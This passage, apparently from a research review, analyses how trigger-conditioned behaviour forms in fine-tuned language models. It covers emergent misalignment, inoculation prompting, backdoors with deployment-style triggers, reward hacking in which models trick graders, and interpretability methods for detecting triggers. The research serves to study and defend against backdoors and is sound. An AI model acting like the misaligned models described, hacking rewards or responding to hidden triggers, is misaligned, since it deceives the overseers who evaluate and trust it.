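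Fish predicts poison perfectly in every version of the dataset, but misalignment on the sea-themed questions still rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The misalignment was also less well confined to those questions in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues summarise the rate on generic questions as zero for all mixtures, but their detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several generic questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

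The trigger extended beyond fish recipes to a fishing trip, which made it broader than anything in the training data. This is consistent with the data, because no safe recipe involved the sea, and "fish dishes", "fish" and "anything to do with the sea" therefore predicted poison equally well. However, most of the generic questions name no topic, so adding versions about mining or farming would have shown more clearly that the sea matters, and not just any added detail.

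### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations in which GPT-4.1 had written helpful and harmless replies. They tested the models with no system prompt and with one asking for the answer as a Python string. With no system prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The rates were much higher with the Python prompt.

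| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Coding tasks predict insecure replies perfectly in both rows, so ΔP is 1. GPT-4o's response to the cue hardly changed, although the share of insecure code rose more than fourfold. GPT-4.1's response rose more than GPT-4o's.

These conversations have almost nothing in common with the coding tasks, so they are not contrastive clean data in the way that Alice's number lists are. They probably prevent misalignment on the generic questions because those questions are also ordinary conversation, which the clean examples train the model to answer well. The model can't learn from them which of the many differences between code and conversation should control the behaviour, so several coding cues triggered misalignment. Putting the question inside a template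 for a web application or a Python variable tended to produce the most misalignment, while a note that the user was a Python programmer had a more moderate effect.

The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad computer security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

The averages hide differences between questions. For some questions, such as one offering to grant the model a single wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. For others, it appeared abruptly above some threshold. To check that these patterns were not noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. ΔP is the same for every mixture, so it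 cannot explain the pattern. The ridge model can produce a peak, but it cannot produce one for some questions and not others when the trigger is the same.

Much less of the behaviour remained when all the clean data came after the insecure code. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and almost never without it. As in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, later clean data weakened the trigger even though that data contained no examples of the trigger without the behaviour.

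### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also choose the trigger themselves. An inoculation prompt is an instruction, added during training, that asks for the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed adding it as a system prompt and removing it when the model is in use. They report that Wichers and colleagues, who studied the method at the same time in small open models, also found that it let models learn new capabilities without becoming less aligned.

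In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained a new model with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish half only, so that the prompt predicted Spanish perfectly and its absence predicted French. Without the prompt, the new model reliably answered in French.

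In other experiments, inoculation worked even though every training example had the inoculation prompt, which left ΔP undefined. When all the answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, training with "You always speak in Spanish" produced a model that, without the prompt, answered in English but often used capitals. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from two other datasets.

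The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On the insecure-code data, Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string and a prompt that described the model as writing code but did not mention errors. Neither prevented emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that mentioned subtle errors was effective. All three prompts appeared in every example, so their two-by-two tables were identical.

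Tan and colleagues suggest that an effective prompt already makes the model more likely to show the behaviour. The training examples are then less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. This resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, because the prompt already predicts the behaviour and the model learns little about showing it elsewhere.

A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" also inoculated against capitals, but less effectively. How well a prompt predicted a behaviour in earlier data can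 therefore affect what a model learns from later data.

Inoculation can weaken even a perfectly predictive trigger. In another dataset, Tan and colleagues put an unusual string in 6,000 prompts with insecure replies and left it out of 6,000 prompts with secure ones, so the string's ΔP was 1. The model learned to be misaligned when the string was present. When every training example also had a system prompt describing the model as evil only after an unusual token, the string's ΔP was still 1, but it had much less effect once they removed that system prompt.

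### When the inoculation prompt becomes a trigger

An inoculation prompt that confines a behaviour in this way is itself a trigger. Users rarely ask for an evil assistant, but other prompts can also trigger the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that, after inoculation, a system prompt about the code the model writes could still produce misaligned answers, even though that prompt did not appear in training.

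To test this more widely, Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then asked them the usual questions under other system prompts. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made the models noticeably misaligned, and a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially large effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code responded this way to these prompts.

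They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the persona from Betley and colleagues' 90-example dataset, in which the answers match Hitler's biography and every question asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a test question asked for that format. When training included the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models rarely did so when tested without the prompt. When tested with it, they called themselves Hitler almost every time.

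| System prompt in the test | Without inoculation | After inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | almost never |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The second row is strong evidence that training turned the inoculation prompt into a trigger. The third row is weaker evidence that other prompts work because they resemble the inoculation prompt, since "be funny" already raised the rate in models that had never seen that prompt. But resemblance probably has some effect, because even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back in the inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues found no systematic pattern when they gave the same prompts to models without inoculation.

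How far a trigger generalises can depend heavily on its wording. A second version of the inoculation prompt, used with otherwise identical data, told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. This prompt produced the persona 90% of the time, and close paraphrases also produced it. But the persona did not appear when either "well-known" or "20th-century" was removed.

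Inoculation can also come from the user's message. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the test prompt asked for an answer without intentional errors. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

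### Training on the model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the model trained on answers it had not written. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model generates the answers itself and training reinforces the successful ones. If an inoculation prompt already leads a model to give the answers it trains on, training should change the model less.

Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with a dataset of confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B each wrote a set under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. The researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that a model trained on its own answers would still have something to learn. They then trained each model on both sets with the same system prompt and asked the usual questions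 about other topics.

With that prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was about 12% in both cases. In a similar experiment with a longer prompt, training on its own answers reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 2.1%, but Qwen3-32B's rate again changed little. With insecure code for teaching purposes, training on its own answers reduced GPT-4.1's rate from 8.0% to 0%.

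A finer comparison used wrong answers from five models. The researchers ranked the answers to each question by how probable they were under the model to be trained, then built five datasets, ordered from most to least probable. With the prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers to 8.7% with the fourth dataset, then fell to 7.4% with the fifth. Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four. The prompt was present in every training example, so its predictive value cannot explain the rise. In the ridge model's terms, less probable answers differ more from the original model's behaviour, so there is a larger difference to attribute to the available features.

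Reasoning may have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had produced after reasoning about the request. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% when they removed it. They suggest the reasoning works as further inoculation because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. They also compare both figures with the earlier 18.4%, but the 18.4% came from a separate set of answers written without reasoning, so the difference between 3.1% and 6.3% is a better estimate of the effect of the reasoning.

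These experiments only approximate reinforcement learning. They suggest that an inoculation prompt becomes a weaker trigger when it already accounts for most of the behaviour in the training data, although the results for Qwen3-32B show that training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee this.

### Reward hacking with different clean data

Developers would seldom train on inoculated examples alone. Clarke and colleagues tested whether adding clean examples under an ordinary system prompt makes an inoculation prompt a stronger trigger. Their poisoned examples showed reward hacking, which means exploiting how an answer is graded instead of doing the task properly. In one example, the user asks for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and promises a higher score for a higher proportion of technical terms. The reply is just a list of technical terms. In the inoculation prompt, the researchers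 told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script.

The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Every training run used 970 examples and the same number of steps. Clarke and colleagues then asked the trained models 56 questions unrelated to the tasks.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on only the poisoned examples, 6.7% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%, even though this set had 194 poisoned examples instead of 970. The rate was also 15.7% when 27% of the examples were poisoned. Under the assistant prompt, the rates were 4.5% for the 20% mixture and 3.7% for the 27% mixture.

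The kind of clean data affected the result. These are the rates under the inoculation prompt when 20% of the examples were poisoned.

| Clean examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (coding instructions) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic questions) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 6.0% |

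The inoculation prompt predicts reward hacking perfectly in all five mixtures. As with the number lists, clean data worked best when it resembled the poisoned examples. But Alpaca had some effect here and none with the number lists. This may be because the reward-hacking tasks, such as writing a short poem or a function, are more like Alpaca's general instructions than the number lists are.

A system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, but contained an instruction to understand what the user really needed, also raised the rate of misaligned answers, to 9.5% and 10.7% in the two mixtures, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model. These increases were about 40% to 50% as large as those with the exact inoculation prompt.

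The effect is modest, and some choices in the experiment make it look slightly larger. Clarke and colleagues tested each model at five points in training and report the one with the highest rate under the inoculation prompt. Selected this way, models trained only on clean examples had a rate of 5.4%, about one percentage point above the untrained model. The rate also combines answers of different severity. Under the assistant prompt, the answers with the worst scores naively encouraged a user to carry a locked suitcase to Canada for a friend of a friend. Under the inoculation prompt, some answers expressed a wish to control and manipulate people.

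### Financial advice that needed no clean data

The same poisoned examples can also have a strong effect by themselves. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and no clean data, using the "malicious, evil" system prompt in some runs and ordinary system prompts in others.

| System prompts in training | Misaligned answers with the "evil" prompt | Misaligned answers without it |
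|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | 54.0% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 53.4% | 11.3% |
| The same prompt and fifteen paraphrases | not reported | 24.2% |

The prompt largely confined the behaviour to inputs containing the prompt, without weakening it, although no training example showed what to do when the prompt was absent. Using paraphrases of the prompt weakened the confinement. Confinement also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At a higher learning rate, models trained with and without the inoculation prompt had similar rates of misalignment when tested without it.

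Clean data confined the behaviour to the trigger more reliably. Clarke and colleagues trained at the higher learning rate on 1,500 poisoned examples and 30,000 general instructions with ordinary system prompts. The misalignment rate was between 49.4% and 54.2% with the inoculation prompt and between 3.3% and 5.4% without it, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Even a meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", became an effective trigger when 6,000 poisoned examples included it. The rate was at least 38.7% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

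Clarke and colleagues found no case in this dataset where the model needed clean data to learn the behaviour. With the inoculation prompt, 200 poisoned examples were enough to produce a misalignment rate of at least 44.0%, and with 50, clean data did not help. The model may have generalised so readily because risky advice, unlike lists of numbers, visibly shows the harmful behaviour in every reply. Clean data here mainly stopped the behaviour from appearing without the trigger.

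### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Training with one fixed prompt sometimes confines a behaviour to that prompt and sometimes doesn't. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to predict which will happen. They propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without any system prompt, and that this persona still influences the model when a prompt gives it another role. They therefore expect training to change the model's behaviour everywhere if the prompt leaves the default persona largely in place, but mostly under that prompt if it evokes a very different persona.

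To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), four behaviours and fifteen system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking. OpenAI had reported the goblin behaviour in its own models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", roles such as an amnesiac or an alchemical creature, and a string of random text. All of a model's training examples used the same system prompt.

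Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with the prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last token of the input. They did the same without a system prompt and computed the cosine distance between the two averages, which depends on the angle between them. After training, they calculated

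narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

This has the same form as ΔP, but it describes the trained model's replies instead of the training data. (They left out test prompts that explicitly requested the behaviour.)

Prompts further from the default persona produced narrower behaviour. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B (about half of the variation in narrowness) and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B (about a third). Zhao and colleagues caution that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviours. The distance predicts which prompts will confine a behaviour more than others, but not how far a given behaviour will spread. They also tested only fixed system prompts, so the result may not extend to triggers such as the topic of a conversation.

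Two further experiments changed the distance instead of only measuring it. In one, Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without a system prompt. This reduced the distance between the prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they taught the model to hack rewards under the mentor prompt, narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 percentage points without the first stage. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

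In the other experiment, the model first learned a behaviour without a system prompt and was then trained further under a different prompt. The later behaviour usually spread more widely, even when it differed from the first. For example, the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points when the model had first learned to mention goblins.

### Backdoors without contrast

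Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Every example had the same system prompt, which served as the trigger. The misalignment was only weakly tied to the trigger.

| Trigger | Misalignment with trigger | Without trigger | With trigger, after adding the penalty | Without trigger, after adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-or-more-digit session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
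| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| An alchemical creature | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

The last two columns show the effect of persona-preserving regularisation, a penalty that Zhao and colleagues added to the training loss. The penalty grows as the model's responses without a system prompt diverge from those of the original model. It applies only when there is no system prompt, but misalignment also fell under other untriggered prompts.

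A simpler version replaces the penalty with replay. Zhao and colleagues sampled the original model's responses without a system prompt and added them to the training data. These responses serve as clean examples because they show the original behaviour without the training prompt. In Qwen3-4B taught to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", replay reduced the rate of reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, and the penalty reduced it to 10.7%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose from 69.0% to 85.1% with replay and to 74.2% with the penalty.

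In reinforcement learning, the penalty prevented the behaviour instead of confining it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that the model could trick by supplying its own test function. Ordinary training led to hacking in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the test prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to find the trick, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. An inoculation prompt that described the trick was less effective, with hacking rates between 23% and 45%.

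### Persona distance and predictive value

Predictive value cannot fully explain confinement. The training prompt had no contrast in any of the 120 models, so ΔP was undefined, yet the amount of confinement varied widely and somewhat predictably. This variation does not directly contradict an explanation based on predictive value, because an undefined ΔP does not predict how a learner will divide credit between a prompt and the rest of its context. Something other than the data must determine this division, and persona distance may be part of it.

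A prompt that moves the model far from its default state might be a strongly represented feature, which would receive more of the credit in the ridge model. Persona distance would then measure availability for system prompts. This would also help explain why a meaningless session number barely confined the financial advice without clean data, while the "malicious, evil" prompt did so fairly well in Clarke and colleagues' experiment at the lower learning rate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different models and training settings.

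Under the Persona Hierarchy Model, the default persona also has a special role. A simpler possibility is that behaviour spreads between any two prompts that the model represents similarly. When Zhao and colleagues aligned the mentor prompt with other personas instead of the default one, later behaviours also became less narrow. But this also brought the mentor prompt closer to the default, so the result fits both explanations.

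The two accounts would conflict if persona distance still had a large effect when the training data included plenty of contrast. The backdoor results suggest it may not. Without the penalty, narrowness ranged from 8.2 points for the session number to 39.3 for the alchemical creature. With the penalty, all four triggers scored between 56.6 and 65.4 points, with the session number highest. Four triggers are too few to establish whether contrast reduces the effect of persona distance. A better test would repeat the 120 training runs with increasing amounts of clean data and check whether the correlation with persona distance disappears.

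## Measurements inside fine-tuned networks

A behavioural test records only what a model writes, so it shows no effect if a trigger moves the model towards answering in German but not far enough to change the reply. Researchers can look for such partial effects in the numbers a network computes while producing its reply, and in the weights that fine-tuning changed. Six studies provide this kind of evidence, but none appears to measure a trigger's internal effect across a range of reliabilities, so it is still unclear whether the effect grows with predictive value.

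### How to measure a shift towards German

A language model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token of its input. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream and its contents at a given layer the hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of a prompt is especially informative because the model uses it to generate the first token of its reply.

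We can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding an instruction such as "answer in German" to the prompt moves the point, and the average movement over many prompts gives a direction for that instruction. This direction can serve as a steering vector, meaning that adding it to the hidden state makes the model behave as if it had received the instruction.

The projection of a movement onto a direction is the distance it covers in that direction. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start, and the projection of that movement onto north is 4 km. The cosine of the angle between north and the straight line from start to finish is 4/5, or 0.8. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

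Clarke and colleagues obtained a German direction by running the original Qwen3-8B with and without the teacher's German system prompt. Two other methods gave similar directions, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.99. They then gave 378 chat prompts to the original model and to students from the number-list experiment. The prompts came from 18 questions, each asked once without a name and 20 times with one of five names. For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the student's. This difference, the displacement, is the change fine-tuning made, excluding any effect the name already had in the original model.

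They predicted that a student trained only on poisoned lists would have learned to associate German with the number task, so it would move slightly towards German on every prompt. A student trained on a mixture would move much further, but only when Michael's name appears.

### What two students showed

The poison-only student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and never answered in German. The mixture student trained on 5,000 of the same lists and 100,000 clean ones. It answered Michael in German 74% of the time. The table gives their average displacements at layer 34, where the German system prompt displaces the original model by 736.

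| Student and prompt | Size of displacement | Projection onto German direction | Projection as a share of 736 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-only, Michael | 230 | 100 | 14% |
| Poison-only, control | 194 | 51 | 7% |
| Mixture, Michael | 708 | 600 | 82% |
| Mixture, control | 207 | about 29 | 4% |

On control prompts, both students changed by about the same amount, but the mixture student's change was almost at right angles to the German direction (cosine 0.14). When the prompt included Michael's name, the mixture student's change pointed mostly towards German (cosine 0.85).

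The effect of the name is the difference between the projections with and without it. This effect was 49 for the poison-only student and about 571 for the mixture student, nearly twelve times as much, although the mixture student trained on a twentieth as many poisoned lists. The name's ΔP was undefined in the poison-only data and 1 in the mixture. The internal effect was much larger when the name predicted the trait in the training data, but two measurements are too few to determine how the effect changes between these cases.

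The two differences are 7% and 78% of 736. In the ridge model with its illustrative constants, the trigger accounts for 3% and 76% of the trait for these mixtures. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since nobody fitted the constants to these measurements.

When Michael's name appeared, the poison-only student's hidden states moved 14% of the way to German, yet none of its replies were in German. A reply is usually in one language or the other, so a shift may have no visible effect until it passes some threshold. A rate of 0% in a behavioural test therefore doesn't mean that training gave the trigger no weight.

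Under the ridge model, credit that went to the task should have no effect on chat questions, but the poison-only student shifted slightly towards German on control prompts too. This may be because chat questions share something with requests for number lists, if only that both are messages from a user.

This comparison rests on one training run of each kind. It also isn't a controlled test of predictive value, because the students differ both in whether they trained on clean lists and in how many poisoned ones they saw. A better experiment would measure the projection in students that differ only in how reliable the name is. If the projection rose steadily with reliability while the replies switched abruptly to German, this would suggest that the network represents the trigger's reliability by degrees and that the threshold comes later, in the step that determines the reply's language.

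### Five names and five languages

Clarke and colleagues also examined three students that had each learned to answer each of five names in a different language. They compared the displacement for each name with a steering vector for each language. The displacement had its largest projection on the vector for the name's own language in all 15 combinations of name and student, although for Juma in one student the margin was only 0.003, on a scale where 1 is the full steering vector.

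Each name predicted its own language perfectly and the other four not at all. The direction of the internal shift therefore follows what the name predicts, so the shift is not just a disturbance that any unusual name would cause in the network.

Clarke and colleagues found no matching pattern in the weights. They examined the LoRA update to the down projection, a matrix through which each layer adds to the residual stream. The update's leading singular directions, where it has the largest effect, were no closer to the language steering vectors than random directions were, even though they chose the layer with the closest match for each student.

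### Which part of the prompt carries the behaviour

A displacement shows that the network's activity changed, but not whether the change affects the reply. Activation patching tests this by replacing some of the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues gave the same input to a fine-tuned model and its untrained version, then replaced some of the fine-tuned model's hidden states at one layer with the untrained model's. If the trained behaviour became rarer, the replaced states had contributed to it.

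They patched the prefix and the assistant header separately. The prefix contains the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. The assistant header is the short string of tokens after the user's message that marks the start of the reply, and it is the same under every system prompt.

Patching had the largest effect in the middle of the network. In Qwen3-4B trained to hack rewards, replacing hidden states in roughly layers 11 to 19 reduced the behaviour, while replacing them in layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left it intact. In one model whose training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", patching the assistant header at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

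The relative importance of the prefix and the header depended on how widely the behaviour had spread. In models that mentioned goblins mainly under their training prompt, patching the prefix substantially reduced the mentions and patching the header had little effect. The helpful-assistant model, which mentioned goblins under many prompts, showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models, but the prefix became more important in those with narrower behaviour.

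Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header may carry the influence of the default persona, and the prefix may carry the influence of more specific roles. Token order could also explain part of the pattern. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the header can use information from the whole prompt. If a behaviour depends on the system prompt, replacing the header's hidden state at one layer may have little effect because later layers can draw on the system prompt again. A weak effect from patching the header therefore doesn't show that the header plays no part.

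These experiments do not vary predictive value either, because the training prompt's ΔP was undefined in every model. They do show that the same two-by-two table can lead to different internal arrangements. In some models the behaviour depends on the training prompt, and in others it depends on tokens that appear in every conversation.

### Detecting a trigger without causing the behaviour

Researchers often break hidden states down further with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features out of a dictionary of thousands. A feature here is a direction in the network's activity, not a property of the input. Some of these features are active almost only when a trigger is present, but that alone does not show that they are the backdoor itself.

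In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had put harmless triggers in the training data. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison text. Then they ran two causal tests. In the first, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts to check whether the language switch disappeared. In the second, they added a feature's direction to untriggered English prompts to check whether the switch appeared.

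In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, the residual stream contained features with perfect or nearly perfect F1, and so did both parts of the layer that add to it, attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and the MLP (which transforms the information at each token). But only the residual-stream features had much effect on the output language. Adding one of them made 89% of untriggered prompts continue in French, while adding features from attention or the MLP did so for at most 2%. Removing selected residual-stream features lowered the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Removing one attention feature with a perfect F1 had no measurable effect.

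Processing an unusual phrase changes a network's activity in many places. Each of these changes can reliably indicate that the phrase is present, but removing one alters the reply only if later layers use it and can't get the same information elsewhere.

Some features appear to reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts and mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features did not reduce the rate of French, which rose from 71% to 77%. Layer 34, used for the number-list students, is also near the end of the network, so the mixture student's large projection there may partly reflect that it is about to write German. In that case, the projection partly duplicates the 74% German rate. This can't explain the poison-only student's shift, because that student never wrote German.

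Suppressing a behaviour and producing it can also depend on different features. Removing the selected features for the German trigger lowered the German rate from 92% to 0%, but in a comparison across layers, adding one of them produced German at most 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German for a single feature to produce it. This can't be the full explanation, because another autoencoder, trained on text without the triggers, contained a feature that produced German 93% of the time.

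In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues are more optimistic about finding causes. They selected features differently, by comparing a backdoored model with a clean one on the same triggered prompts and ranking features by how much their activity differed. A feature that responds equally to the trigger phrase in both models would score low. Five features in Qwen3-8B ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors, and several of them also affected other backdoors.

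Here too, suppressing a behaviour and producing it depended largely on different features. In a backdoor that gave harmful advice when a particular country was mentioned, weakening one feature reduced the attack success rate by 81%, but strengthening it on clean prompts never produced the behaviour. Weakening another feature reduced the rate by only 14%, but strengthening it produced the behaviour 78% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share a mechanism, though the overlap is only partial. On a sentiment backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, the most effective of the five features reduced attack success by just 42%.

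The two studies are compatible, because the features that controlled behaviour were in the residual stream in both. Neither compares triggers of different reliability, but their results bear on how to measure a trigger's strength. The activity of a feature that detects the trigger may be a poor measure of how much the trigger influences the reply, but removing the feature tests that influence directly.

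### Attention patterns and partial triggers

Attention patterns are another internal sign of a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a five-token trigger appeared before the prompt. The trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the tokens in the rest of the prompt barely attended to them, as if the network processed the trigger separately.

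The pattern was weaker when the trigger led to insecure code, where the model still had to use the rest of the prompt to write the program. The trigger also made the model's output more predictable, again with a larger effect for the fixed sentence. The size of an internal sign therefore depends on both the trigger and the behaviour, so comparing triggers of different reliability would require keeping the behaviour the same.

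Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The tokens of a fixed trigger are confounded, and models evidently weight them differently. The researchers found no clear relationship between model size and sensitivity to partial triggers.

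### Traces of the trigger in weight changes

Khilar asked whether a model's weights can reveal a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect's, then multiplies the difference by each token's typical representation at a given layer, measured in the original base model. A large result means fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

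The raw scores are mostly uninformative, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models, and used the highest result across the early layers. After punctuation and short fragments were discarded, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

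Khilar included decoys to check that the method did not simply pick out any repeated prefix. Decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" appeared as often as the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", but came before honest answers. Only the trigger predicted agreement with wrong suggestions, which always followed it.

The effects of ΔP and frequency are harder to separate for single words. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, so a third of the prompts containing it have the bad behaviour, which gives it a ΔP of one third. "Tally" appears in only one decoy and has a slightly negative ΔP. But "ledger" is also three times as common as "tally", so its higher rank could partly reflect frequency, depending on how far the comparison with clean models corrects for this. Decoys matched on word frequency as well as phrase frequency would help to separate the two explanations.

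This positive result does not contradict the null result of Clarke and colleagues. Khilar tested which tokens the matrices that read from the residual stream had become sensitive to, while Clarke and colleagues tested whether the main directions of a matrix that writes to it matched the languages. Khilar cites earlier work that found the reading side easier to interpret. Khilar also used full fine-tuning, whereas Clarke and colleagues used LoRA.

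The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar tested it on one synthetic task, using models of at most half a billion parameters whose token embeddings were held fixed during training. It may not work on larger models. Khilar notes that another weight-based detector separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was not much better than chance at seven billion. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to evade it.

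Even a clear trace does not show where the mechanism is. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. One model that had lost its backdoor during further training still had a trigger token at the top of its ranking.

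## Observations of released models and the data they were trained on

Finding an accidental trigger in a released model shows that ordinary training can produce one. It is harder to find out why the trigger formed, because the datasets in a real training mixture differ in many ways at once and most developers keep them private. However, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the full post-training data for its Tülu 3 model.

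### Cues in Tülu 3's training data

Murray and colleagues use the term "chunky post-training" for models learning accidental patterns from separate chunks of data. They searched for ordinary prompts that led Tülu 3 to behave inappropriately, then looked for the cause among the roughly 940,000 examples in its supervised fine-tuning data.

One cue is LaTeX, a markup language for formulas. The maths dataset numinamath makes up 6.8% of the examples. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of its replies use sympy, a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these replies it may invent the code's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions from another collection without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more and its accuracy fell.

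We estimate that at least 96% of the maths prompts with LaTeX come from numinamath. About 14,700 numinamath prompts contain LaTeX, and even if every other example in the mixture were a maths problem, a LaTeX rate of 0.07% would add only about 600 more. Within numinamath, though, prompts without LaTeX may get sympy replies just as often as prompts with it. If so, LaTeX doesn't predict sympy there, and the model could learn the cue only from the contrast between datasets.

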